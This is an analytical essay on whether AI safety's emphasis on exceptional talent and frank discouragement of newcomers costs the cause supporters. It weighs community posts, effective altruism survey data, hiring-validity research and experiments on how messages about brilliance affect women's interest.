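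Some of the fear may rest on a misunderstanding. One commenter on Chan's post wrote that junior people "wildly overestimate" how often senior people form lasting bad opinions of them. This commenter almost never reached a confident negative view from a single meeting, and expected people to change a lot within a year or two. Another commenter had mentored newcomers who live far from any AI safety hub and know the field only through text and occasional calls. Distance may have spared the German commenter the remarks that people make in person, but it made online remarks matter more to these newcomers. A few discouraging lines had put some of them off more than anything else had, because they heard so little else from the field.

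The problem has probably grown. A reader who came back to Chan's post in late 2024 thought it had become more relevant, because more people wanted to join while many mentors had switched to doing research themselves. That left less time to assess each newcomer, so people relied more on rules of thumb.

Almost everyone who tells these stories stayed in the field. Chan and Barnes stayed long enough to disprove a harsh judgment. Someone who believed a similar judgment and left for another career never found out whether it was wrong, and has little reason to post on LessWrong. The published stories therefore probably make harsh judgments look mistaken more often than they are, and they leave out most of the people whom such judgments drove away. People who leave don't necessarily feel wronged, and one who commented on the 2022 post wished that somebody had warned them more plainly.

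Chan gives some second-hand evidence about departures. He had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after two training programmes rejected them, and to "far too many people" who were too scared to apply for any technical research position after one bad encounter with a top researcher at a conference. He gives no count, and he doesn't say whether any of them also stopped supporting the cause in other ways, such as donating.

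### From one job to the whole cause

For allies, the most important part of the argument is whether anybody moves from "I can't do this job" to "they don't want me," and this part has the least evidence. One limited example is a LessWrong question whose title asks how people who lack the brains or technical skill for work on AI risk could still help to reduce it, and ends with "(which is most people?)". The questioner assumed that most people fall below the bar but still asked how they could help, so believing in a high threshold had not led the questioner to conclude that everyone else is useless.

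Much of the discussion under that title is about looking after researchers. The suggestions include personal chefs, health coaches who would monitor brain activity, sensitive friends to sit with researchers when they feel low, and mentors for young geniuses, who wouldn't need a genius's IQ themselves. On this view, ordinary people help mainly by keeping exceptional people in good condition. One reply argued that good policy matters more than talented researchers, and another pointed to operations, movement-building, communication, web design and policy. Nobody mentioned voting or protesting. This is one eccentric thread, so it can't show what most newcomers think, but it is an example of someone asking the field directly what the majority should do and getting hardly any answers the majority could use.

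A short EA Forum post tried to correct the belief that only people above a very high bar can contribute to AI safety. Its writer argued that people can be valuable members of the community without doing groundbreaking research. Humility, a willingness to keep learning and an effort to understand other people's views can make up for some lack of raw intelligence. Good listeners and people who give feedback or emotional support are also useful, particularly now that mentors are scarce. The writer conceded that people below some baseline of intelligence would struggle to be a net help, but thought this mattered little because most effective altruists are "quite smart anyway".

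That will comfort somebody who is already an effective altruist, but an outsider still learns that there is a cut-off and that most people in the community have cleared it. The suggested contributions also take place within the community, among people who discuss each other's ideas. A commenter more usefully separated the bar for contributing, which is low, from the bar for being paid to contribute, which is high. The commenter thinks that people often confuse the two, and that anyone who considers AI risk the most important problem should try to do more about it whether or not they ever get a job doing so.

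Even well-meaning people tend to think of help as skilled work. When a commenter on the 2022 post said that they had given up on AI safety, another reader thanked them for trying and suggested training newcomers, commenting on research proposals or assisting with outreach. The reader added that outreach depends more on personal fit and can more easily do harm. The commenter had already fallen short on one kind of aptitude, and now learned that outreach required another. The German commenter was more welcoming and listed many useful occupations, including accountants, lawyers, designers and therapists. The list ended with everyone else, who could help by affirming that the cause is worthwhile. People in these discussions rarely invite others to help simply by supporting the cause in public.

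The words people use for supporters may blur the matter further. A commenter on *Movement collapse scenarios*, an EA Forum post, warned of "too much elitism" and noted that effective altruists talk about the "core" and the "middle" of the movement in a way that confuses commitment with prominence. Somebody who has given a tenth of their income for fifteen years but knows nobody important is very committed, yet could easily be seen as peripheral. The same discussion touches on the difference between the value a person provides and the value a person has, which is clear in theory but easy to forget at social events where people first ask what you work on.

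Being judged low in aptitude probably hurts more when the movement takes up more of a person's life. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 43% said personal contacts were important for keeping them involved, more than named anything else. For someone whose friends are all in the movement, a low opinion of their ability threatens their friendships as well as their career. A nurse in Ohio who has read two articles about AI has no standing in the community to lose, and will probably never hear how anyone rates her research ability. This kind of discouragement should therefore be strongest among people already close to the field and weakest among the general public, where most potential allies are.

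### Inviting people and then rejecting them

Recruiters can discourage people by inviting everyone in and rejecting most of them later, or by warning most people off at the start. The job-seekers who complained in 2018 and 2019 had mostly experienced the first, and Chan encountered the second at his workshop.

In *Towards better EA career advice*, an EA Forum post from about 2018, a user called lexande wrote that many of their friends said reading the 80,000 Hours website made them feel "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless". The site recommended careers that most readers could not get into, and lexande found almost no concrete advice there about what to do instead. Its examples of a last-resort plan included moving back in with parents, returning to a summer job at a deli and sleeping on a friend's sofa. Lexande pointed out that not everyone has parents or a friend who can take them in,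 and that the deli might not rehire them.

According to one commenter, the disappointment arose because local groups, on official advice, sent new members to 80,000 Hours before anything had filtered out the majority who were poor candidates for its top careers. The commenter was not surprised that "a huge fraction" came away demoralised. The commenter conceded that this might still do the most good overall, if reaching one person who would change the world meant discouraging many who never would, but thought that a movement that chooses to be a community has some duty to look after its members. Another participant doubted that the policy was even efficient, since people who might have had an extraordinary impact could be put off by advice given without concern for what became of them if they failed.

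80,000 Hours answered that it did not have enough evidence to say that a huge fraction were demoralised. It knew of several cases and had reasons to expect more, but it had also heard from plenty of people who had become more motivated and ambitious. It said that when it wrote for a broad audience, people well placed to enter its priority careers found the advice too simple and stopped reading, but when it mentioned the very competitive careers, other readers often concluded that nothing on the site suited them. It had chosen to concentrate on the well-placed readers, the smaller group, because it thought filling a few key roles would do more good.

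This is the closest thing to direct evidence that talk of exceptional roles makes people discount ordinary ones. 80,000 Hours was well placed to see this effect and had no motive to invent it. The same website told readers that nearly anyone in a rich country could do enormous good by donating, but someone who has just read a list of jobs they can't have may not take in that message.

An organisation can also invite people and then disappoint them by accident. From about 2017, the 80,000 Hours website carried a form for people interested in becoming China specialists, with the words "speak to us". The applications went to an outside contractor, who did not reply to people he decided not to talk to. About 200 people had filled in the form before anyone noticed the problem in 2020. 80,000 Hours thought some of them had probably concluded that its main advice service had rejected them, and that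 the silence could have discouraged some from getting involved in effective altruism at all. In its review of 2019, it had already admitted to paying too little attention to its effect on the movement's culture. "More warmth and appreciation" was one remedy that came up at a meeting of the movement's leaders that year.

Fixing either problem makes the other worse. Stating the odds bluntly saves applicants months of wasted effort but frightens off more people at the outset, while encouraging everyone to apply leaves more applicants disappointed. Rejection is also more visible than early discouragement, because rejected applicants leave a record and some write about the experience, but nobody counts the people who leave after reading one intimidating page. Since most potential allies would never apply for anything, early warnings probably matter more for them than rejections do.

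Rejected applicants are still worth keeping as allies, because they already know the subject and cared enough to apply. The summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship alone left 2,077 people without an offer. Organizations can soften a rejection letter with very little effort. The manager of a shared office for AI safety workers commented on Chan's post that, in its standard rejection, the office tells applicants that a no isn't "a strong judgment about a person's work". The office also invites them to apply again with a new project, and to visit if they are ever working with a member.

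### What surveys of leavers show

The most detailed figures come from the 2019 survey of effective altruists, which covers the whole movement, including people who care mainly about global poverty or animals. Of 1,934 respondents, 43% said their interest in effective altruism had grown over the past year and 18% said it had fallen. Among those who explained why their interest had fallen, the most common reasons were being too busy (18%), disagreeing with the movement about which causes matter most (12%), and feeling that there was little more to gain from it (10%).

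The survey team also asked what stopped people from getting more involved. About three in ten named a lack of suitable jobs, and about a quarter said that it was too hard to get an EA job. Highly involved respondents were more likely to say that EA jobs were too hard to get. Less involved respondents, who are more like allies, were more likely to say that they had no friends in the movement, had no local group or didn't know where to donate. They seem to have lacked contacts and information more than confidence. But women were more likely than men to choose the answers "elitist" and "not welcoming".

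Since people who have left a movement seldom fill in its surveys, the team asked respondents about others. Some 27% knew somebody who had been involved and no longer was. Asked to think of one such person who would have been a good fit, they gave these reasons for the loss of interest, with more than one allowed:

| Reason for losing interest | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest in the movement's ideas | 31% |
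| Bad experiences with other effective altruists | 30% |
| Lack of concrete ways to put the ideas into practice | 28% |
| No friends or community interested in the movement | 25% |
| A change in life circumstances | 21% |

Two of these answers are compatible with the argument about aptitude. A humiliating conversation about someone's intelligence would count as a bad experience, and a person who believes that only elite jobs matter would find few ways to act. But rudeness, harassment and political quarrels are bad experiences too, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them. Respondents were also guessing at other people's motives. When the people who left had been among the most involved, respondents were especially likely to say they didn't know the reason. They were also more likely to mention bad experiences than when the people had been less involved, which fits the idea that discouragement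 does the most harm among those who are heavily involved.

*More empirical data on value drift* tries to measure how many people leave the effective altruism (EA) community. It counts people as dropouts only if they have stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it commonly considers high-impact. In one group, nobody had dropped out after six years, although 14% had become less involved. One of the 24 people classed as speakers had dropped out. Twenty of those speakers worked at EA organisations, so their low dropout rate is weak evidence about newcomers who never found a place in the movement.

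A study in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* looked at how long people stay in the movement by checking whether they kept answering its surveys. Some who stopped answering presumably remained involved. In a discussion of the study, one participant argued that this could not fully explain the apparent dropout, because Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, had also lost members. The participant had the impression that many of those who left had never been closely engaged with effective altruism. These people sound much like allies, and a survey of committed effective altruists could easily miss them.

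Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* (2024) gives more recent figures. The survey followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a celebrated effective altruist, so many respondents had a reason to pull back that was unrelated to aptitude. Of those who answered, 6.8% had stopped engaging with the movement online, 6.3% had permanently stopped promoting its ideas or projects, 5.5% had stopped attending events, 4.3% had stopped working on its projects and only 2.5% had stopped donating. Some respondents may never have donated, which would lower that last figure, but the pattern suggests that people can stop liking a community and still support what it stands for. When a reader asked how the team had allowed for people who had left and never saw the survey, the team said that dissatisfied people might be less likely to take part, or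 more likely because they had something to complain about.

The larger AI safety fellowships could survey past applicants to learn whether rejection drives away allies. They can contact thousands of people they have turned down, including many who only just missed a place. A year or two after the decision, they could ask those who narrowly missed out and those who narrowly got in whether they donate, write to politicians or recommend the cause to friends. Comparing the two groups would measure how rejection affects people who had already decided to apply. The survey would not reach people who heard that the work was for geniuses and never applied. To study them, somebody would have to try different recruitment messages.

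## What is the case for a high bar and frank discouragement?

People who defend a high bar usually believe that a few researchers will do most of the useful work. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* argued that an army should search for exceptional generals if they are worth 1,000 times as much as good ones, but that the search makes far less sense if they are worth only three times as much. The commenter thought searching for outliers is the only option when nobody knows how to train people, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's long series of teaching essays had not produced a second Yudkowsky.

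A lot depends on how many good generals an exceptional one is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one general in a hundred is exceptional. If he is worth 1,000 good generals, he supplies 91% of the hundred's total value, and the army would gain by trading all the others for one more like him. If he is worth three, he supplies about 3%, and a second one isn't worth losing four good generals.

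### How unequal is people's work?

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total. In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed research on scientific citations, start-up values, income and media sales. The top 1% accounted for from 4% to more than 80% of the total, depending on the field. Among workers such as cooks and mail carriers, the top 1% accounted for less than 4%.

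*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes an old rule of thumb that half of all scientific papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. By that rule, about 25 of the roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers in the 2025 count would write half of the field's papers. But the review also calls the formula behind the rule too simple, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their value.

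In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd gave one reason for such large gaps. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, a small advantage at each step adds up to a big difference in results. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time will complete the task 82% of the time, compared with 36% for someone who gets each step right 95% of the time. Such gaps are not inevitable, however. A reader of the review who works in finance calculated that if output were the product of two traits that each vary as much as IQ does, the top 1% would produce only 1.6% of the total.

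Past success can also exaggerate differences in ability. Scientists tend to cite papers that others have already cited, and *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that chance alone can make citation counts very unequal. Recruiters need to predict who will do well, and unequal past results aren't enough for that, since even a winning lottery ticket had the same chance as any other before the draw. Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence for such predictions in science, where past citations predict future ones and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. They still think that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work, but the review left them "a little less confident" of it.

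One commenter on the review asked what a funder loses by backing a good scientist instead of the best one. The best scientist may get 1,000 more citations, but the good one's work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist may end up using that work.

Even very heavy tails are mainly an argument for attracting many applicants and choosing carefully among them. 80,000 Hours drew that conclusion and advised employers to invest heavily in both advertising and selection. Discouraging people before they apply only makes sense if their attempts have a downside.

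### What a failed attempt costs

Weak research might do harm. A commenter in the 2022 discussion wrote that bad alignment work "can easily be very net negative". The commenter wanted people to filter themselves to some extent because much alignment work, unlike medicine, happens outside any institution with a clear filter.

The examples people give of harmful work don't really support a high bar for ability. *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that danger to the world doesn't excuse sloppy work. It opens with Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who would have passed almost any test of talent but whose celebrated stem-cell research was fraudulent. A reader replied that the post's examples were about honesty more than quality, and that work that looks sloppy by normal standards will often be the best choice in a crisis.

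It is easier to believe that a low bar would waste mentors' time, since a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors. One participant in the 2022 discussion had heard from several researchers that less than six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic. The participant also reported an estimate by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who has tried to train others, that people work through about five years of bad ideas before having possibly good ones. If that is right, a mentor who takes on the wrong person may not find out for years. But then almost everyone looks unpromising at first, including those who will eventually succeed. And only people who ask for a mentor take up mentors' time, so this is no reason to discourage people who would donate or vote.

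Failed attempts also hurt applicants. The commenter who wished for a plainer warning had given up on AI safety and taken a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. This person wanted guidance for newcomers to include a warning that anyone below the required level should not "even try", and expected that pushing too many effective altruists into the field would make more of them suffer. The commenter wasn't sure they would have believed such a warning, though.

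They also wanted a less severe option, a guide to AI safety careers written for the reader's own benefit. People choosing an ordinary profession can look up how to get in, what it pays and how to avoid burning out, but advice on AI safety careers tends to be written partly for the benefit of the whole movement. A guide for the reader could give acceptance rates and typical job search times without telling anyone they aren't smart enough.

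Frankness may help most when someone is pursuing AI safety work out of guilt. One participant worried more about people who feel obliged to do the work than about people who love it but don't seem good enough yet, since the latter may improve and are at least enjoying themselves. Another described people who believe that the world will end unless somebody solves alignment, so anything else seems pointless, but who also believe that they aren't good enough to help. Permission to stop could be a relief to them. But the belief that they aren't good enough already torments them, and hearing it again won't help much unless they also hear that they can do something else worthwhile.

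### Wentworth's physicists

Wentworth made a much broader case for a high bar in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks they work on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglect the ones that will decide whether humanity survives.

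Wentworth illustrated the cause with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. When this happens across the field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob. Wentworth added that newcomers who do notice a hard problem tend to turn away from it because they can't see where to start.

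Wentworth mainly blamed recruitment through EA student clubs. He said these attract "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools", who aren't skilled enough to see a way into the hard problems. He put the necessary level at roughly that of a "physics postdoc", though he didn't think a doctorate was required and has only an undergraduate degree himself. In later replies to readers, he said he was thinking mostly of how much applied mathematics physicists know, and less of raw intelligence. He wanted the field to recruit people at that level and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

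Wentworth's whole argument depends on his claim that most current work misses the point. He assumed this in the essay and referred readers who wanted to dispute it elsewhere. In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one reviewer rejected the premise, writing that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a correct decision to work on problems that people can solve. The reviewer also thought it normal for most work in a field to be poor while a few people do good work. A second reviewer disliked the speculation about other researchers' mental failings and found "recruit smarter people to the field" an uninteresting solution. A third thought Wentworth was right to see a problem in EA recruiting, but believed that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

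The first reviewer also accused Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows. Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter from MATS had reported that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were typically working professionals. By the same account, student groups were the sixth largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures are good evidence against Wentworth's description of the pipeline, at least for one large programme, but they don't show how many fellows could do what he thinks a physics postdoc can do.

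Wentworth based his claim that physicists would do better on his own experience, including a conference called ILIAD where he saw many people making progress. One reader asked whether anyone had given the core problems to physics postdocs to see if they made progress or just spent longer stuck. That test would be worth running before rebuilding recruitment around physicists.

The essay also drew a reply from a physics doctoral student who was almost exactly the kind of person Wentworth had just said the field needs. The student wanted to help and had a record of teaching themselves whatever a project required, but did not "feel like a great candidate" because they lacked concrete ideas about AI research.

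### Can anyone tell early?

A high bar only helps if someone can tell who meets it. The senior community member who misjudged Chan in 2015 admitted the mistake two years later. Another commenter in the 2022 discussion had made a bad first impression on a widely respected friend, who later came to think very highly of them. Apparently nobody else had ever risen so far in the friend's opinion. That could mean the friend rarely misjudges people, or that people who make a bad first impression rarely get a second look.

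Psychologists who study hiring offer better evidence. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarised how well common selection methods predict performance at work. They report correlations, where 0 means a method has no predictive value and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the share of people scoring in the top tenth who would also perform in the top tenth, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

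| Method | Correlation with performance | Share of its top tenth who belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0 | 10% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 17% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 22% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 23% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 28% |
| Typical combination of methods | 0.47 | 31% |

A good selection process finds about three times as many top performers as chance would, but it still misses roughly 70% of them. A chat at a conference most resembles the unstructured interview, the weakest method here. Tests of general mental ability do better, but Sackett and colleagues put their correlation with job performance well below the 0.51 that psychologists had accepted since 1998, and a newer estimate is only 0.23. Some specialists consider this downward revision premature.

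Hiring methods tied closely to the job tend to predict performance best, but some don't suit beginners, because it isn't useful to test newcomers on skills they would learn after joining. The people recruiters most often discourage are therefore among the hardest to assess.

These figures come from many kinds of job, but AI safety recruiters may care more about finding the exceptional few. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, chess and sport. In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors. Of all the athletes who competed internationally at either level, only about one in eight did so at both. The pattern in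 chess was similar.

Early success is still informative. Athletes who reached international junior championships had odds of reaching the senior ones about 49 times as high as everyone else's. But fewer than 1% of young athletes get that far, and the remaining group is so large that it produces 72% of those who later reach senior championships. A coach who told everyone in that group to give up would be right about nearly all of them but would lose those future competitors. The same could be true of an AI safety recruiter, although alignment research lacks the clear results that sports produce every season.

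The review also makes a more surprising but less secure claim. Güllich and colleagues found that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had tended to do worse early on. Nobel laureates, for example, had less citation impact in their early years than nominees who never won. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) suggested that this might result from looking only at people who had already succeeded, and remarked that short players do well in the NBA. A short man has to be extraordinarily good at everything else to get into the league, so shortness can look like an advantage among the players even though height helps. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard making the same criticism in more detail. If he is right, the finding is no reason to look for slow starters, but the criticism doesn't affect the 72% figure.

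Another difficulty with a high bar is that recruiters have to judge people by something visible, such as papers, test scores or the results of a short project. In Wentworth's own story, Bob has results to show after a few months and Alice does not, so a stricter version of the usual selection process would probably admit more people like Bob.

### When would a discouraging message pay?

If a selective message attracts some strong researchers who would have ignored a friendlier one but loses some allies, it is worthwhile when the total value of the extra researchers exceeds that of the lost allies.

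Suppose the message reaches 16,000 people and, as in the earlier example, one in sixteen withholds support because of it. The cause loses 1,000 allies. If it gains two researchers, the gain equals the loss if each researcher is worth 500 allies. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the result for others.

| Net gain in researchers | Allies lost | Value of a researcher, in allies | Result, in allies |
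|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | gain of 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 | loss of 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | gain of 500 |
| −1 | 1,000 | 300 | loss of 1,300 |

Someone who agrees with Wentworth that a handful of people might solve the central problem will value a researcher at far more than 1,000 allies, so almost any loss of support will seem acceptable. The figure will be much lower for someone who thinks safety depends mainly on legislation. These two people could agree about how the message affects its audience and still disagree about whether to use it.

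In the last row, the message puts off more good researchers than it attracts, so it fails however much a researcher is worth. Defenders of frank discouragement should worry most about this case, because the message fails even if losing allies doesn't matter. The physics student's doubts suggest that this can happen, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it does.

A recruiter may be able to set a high bar without discouraging allies by stating it only to prospective researchers. An email asking physics departments for people with strong applied mathematics skills won't discourage a nurse from writing to her senator, because she will never see it. The email could still put off capable physicists who underrate themselves, so it would need to describe the work and the skills required instead of asking for brilliance.

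It is harder to limit such a message to its intended audience on a public website or forum. 80,000 Hours found this when its one site had to serve both the few people who might get its priority jobs and everyone else. Wentworth told the researchers he was criticising that they were not his intended audience. One commenter agreed that the post was not for them, but still replied to say what had annoyed them about it.

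## Do messages about brilliance change who wants to join?

A recruiter can ask for a specific skill, such as applied mathematics, or for brilliance. Psychologists have studied for about a decade whether asking for brilliance changes who is interested. Their experiments suggest that women are less interested when a message asks for brilliance than when it asks for dedication. The effect on men is smaller and may be zero. None of the studies below concerned AI safety, and nearly all are about choosing a job or a subject to study.

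### The theory

In *The Brilliance Paradox*, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie and the psychologist Andrei Cimpian recall that philosophers in the 1980s sometimes spoke of "the Beam", an imaginary spotlight of intellect that could light up the hardest problems. A few philosophers were said to be born with it, and everyone else would always trail behind them. Leslie and Cimpian came to suspect that stories like this affect who enters a field.

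Their theory combines two beliefs. The first, a brilliance belief, is that success in a field depends on exceptional intellectual ability. People who hold it may also value hard work, but they think it isn't enough on its own. The second is a stereotype that some groups, such as women, are less likely to have this ability. Where both beliefs are common, members of those groups may doubt that they would succeed, and teachers and employers may doubt it too, so fewer people from those groups enter the field.

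The theory is meant to explain differences in women's representation across fields that a general avoidance of science does not explain. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015) report in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* that in 2011 American women earned 54% of doctorates in molecular biology but only 18% in physics, and 72% in psychology but 31% in philosophy. Academics in physics and philosophy put more weight on brilliance than those in psychology do.

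All of this could hold even if the brilliance belief is true. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025), a review by supporters of the theory, takes no position on whether any field really needs exceptional people. So Wentworth could be right about the level that alignment requires, and saying so could still put off some of the people who have reached it.

### Evidence from academic fields

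The first large test was *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* (2015), by Leslie, Cimpian and two colleagues. They surveyed about 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 fields at American research universities. Participants rated four statements about success in their own field, for example that being a top scholar takes "a special aptitude that just can't be taught". The researchers averaged the answers for each field and compared them with the share of its doctorates that went to women. Women earned a smaller share of doctorates in fields with stronger brilliance beliefs, as did Black graduates. The pattern for women held both within the sciences and within the humanities and social sciences.

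The researchers tested three other explanations for why some fields have fewer women. Women might avoid fields with very long working hours, or prefer fields that involve understanding people to those that involve analysing abstract systems. They might also be scarcer in the most selective fields if fewer women than men had extremely high ability. When the researchers put all three explanations into one statistical model with the brilliance beliefs, only the beliefs clearly predicted the share of women.

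The survey had many respondents but compared only 30 fields, which makes it hard to separate several explanations. Academics might also have come to believe that their field requires brilliance because it is mostly male. Meyer and colleagues examined this possibility by asking members of the public about the same fields and having them guess how many women each field had. Among people with some university experience, brilliance beliefs still predicted the actual share of women after the researchers controlled for these guesses.

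*The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* (Storage, Horne and colleagues, 2016) uses more than 14 million reviews from RateMyProfessors.com, where students anonymously review their teachers. The researchers counted how often the two words appeared in each field. Fields where students used them more had fewer women and African Americans among their graduates, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, even after the researchers allowed for average maths scores. They gave reviews of male and female teachers equal weight, so a field couldn't get a high score just by having more male teachers. But a student who calls a lecturer brilliant is praising that lecturer, and may not think that everyone in the field has to be brilliant. Leslie and Cimpian were also among the researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

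A later study, according to Bauer and colleagues, tracked movement between fields using the career profiles of more than 85,000 academics around the world. Women were underrepresented among people entering fields where people strongly believe success requires brilliance, and overrepresented among those leaving. Academics in these fields also rated them as less welcoming to women, which statistically accounted for about 35% of the gender gap in entry.

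### The argument over mathematics

Physics, mathematics and engineering are fields where brilliance is prized, but they also require a lot of maths, so maths might explain the 2015 survey's link between brilliance beliefs and the share of women. The original researchers had compared fields by their combined scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American graduate admissions test, and found no link with the share of women. *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”* (Ginther and Kahn, 2015) objected that a combined score hides the difference between maths and verbal ability. Across the 28 fields with GRE scores, the share of women had a correlation of −0.79 with the average maths score and −0.58 with brilliance beliefs.

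They then reran the original model with the maths score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two added. The effect of brilliance beliefs fell by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. When they gave more weight to fields with more respondents, the effect almost disappeared.

Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, replied that these three additions overlap too much to go into one model. A field's maths and verbal scores determine their ratio almost exactly, so the model can't show which of the three matters. The standard measure of this overlap, which statisticians like to keep below 10, averaged more than 1,100 in the critics' models. Taken literally, one result would absurdly mean that a modest rise in the ratio of maths to verbal scores cuts women's share of a field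 by more than 17 times the difference in that share between history and mathematics.

Cimpian and Leslie ran 22 other models, and brilliance beliefs were a significant predictor in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the models are nearly identical and in one the overlap measure averages 25. Comparing a few models from both sides is more informative. The numbers in the table show how many standard deviations lower a field's share of women is when its brilliance belief is one standard deviation stronger. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

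| What the model adds to the original | Who ran it | Effect of brilliance belief | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ginther and Kahn | −0.51 | below 0.01 |
| Maths and verbal scores | Cimpian and Leslie | −0.38 | 0.04 |
| The same, weighted by precision of the belief scores | Cimpian and Leslie | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| The same, weighted by number of respondents | Ginther and Kahn | −0.32 | 0.13 |
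| Maths and verbal scores and their ratio, weighted by respondents | Ginther and Kahn | −0.03 | 0.89 |

The reply is convincing about the last row, which has the severe overlap. The three rows above it include both scores but not the ratio, and they give similar effects, somewhat smaller than the original. Whether the effect is significant depends on technical choices such as the weighting. Maths probably explains part of the original finding, but 28 fields are too few to say exactly how much.

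Cimpian and Leslie also argue that controlling for maths scores may hide some of the effect, since girls who believe that maths takes a special gift may study less of it and score lower. Ginther and Kahn also think beliefs about ability matter a great deal, but they think the important ones are those of parents and teachers of young children, and that the beliefs of university staff come too late to make much difference.

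### Experiments on interest

Experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assign who reads about brilliance. Lin Bian, Leslie and colleagues reported six of them in *Messages about brilliance undermine women's interest in educational and professional opportunities* (2018). In the first, 199 students read about an internship that sought either brilliant or dedicated people, and other experiments described a job or a university course. Women, but not men, were less interested in the opportunities that called for brilliance. Women also expected to feel more anxious in those settings and less similar to the other people in them.

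In the sixth experiment, the gap between men's and women's interest remained even when the message described brilliance as something people can develop. A recruiter who accepts the complaint that AI safety treats ability as fixed might still ask for brilliant people but add that anyone can become brilliant. This result suggests that adding this wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

Children respond similarly. Bauer and colleagues describe experiments in the United States and South Korea in which girls of six or seven were less interested than boys in an unfamiliar game that researchers said was for children who are "really, really smart". When they said the same game was for children who try really hard, girls were as interested as boys.

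The best later test comes from a different research group. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) adapted the job advertisements from the 2018 experiments and tested them on three new groups of American adults. One version asked for a "high IQ" and "natural intelligence", the other for a strong work ethic and consistent effort. Participants imagined they had been out of work for a couple of weeks and rated their interest in the job.

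In the first of these experiments, with 194 people, the advertisement asking for brilliance lowered women's interest but not men's. In the second, with 399, it lowered interest overall, and the researchers found no significant difference between men and women. The third was the largest, with 991 people, and the only one for which they registered their analysis in advance. Women were again less interested in the job that required brilliance, and men's interest did not fall significantly.

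The statistics from the largest experiment imply that women who read about brilliance were about 0.5 standard deviations less interested than women who read about dedication, assuming the groups were equal in size. This is a moderate effect, which puts the average woman in the brilliance group at about the 31st percentile of the dedication group. Men's interest was about 0.16 standard deviations lower, a result compatible with no effect but also with a drop of about a third of a standard deviation. "Women but not men" is therefore a fair summary of which results were significant, but it is less reliable as evidence that the brilliance message doesn't put men off.

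Lourenco and colleagues were more interested in the effect of having more women already in the job. The advertisements in their second and third experiments also gave the proportions of men and women on the staff. In the second experiment, women were about 0.8 standard deviations more interested in the job when 75% of the staff were women than when 75% were men. They even expected to fit in better at a mostly female company that wanted brilliance than at a mostly male one that wanted dedication.

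Wording and the makeup of the staff probably both affect women's sense of belonging, and the staff often matter more. The second experiment also suggested that wording makes no difference when most of the staff are men, which would mean that a mostly male field gains little from changing its advertisements. But that finding was only just significant, rested on about 50 women in each group, and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Rewriting an advertisement is much faster than changing who works in the field.

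### Belonging and stereotype threat

Supporters of the theory think talk of brilliance works mainly by making people feel they wouldn't belong. Bauer and colleagues separate two versions of this feeling. A woman might think she isn't the right sort of person for the job, or that the people there would see her that way. The second is close to stereotype threat, the worry that others will judge you through a stereotype about your group.

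The distinction matters for the argument about allies, because someone who expects others to look down on her is closer to concluding that the cause doesn't want her than someone who only doubts her own ability. The 2018 experiments provide a little evidence that self-doubt matters more. Women's greater anxiety was linked to feeling that they were unlike the other people and fell short of what the job required, and a measure of worry about being judged by their gender did not explain it. Bauer and colleagues tentatively read the results the same way, but say that nobody has properly compared self-doubt with the fear of being judged.

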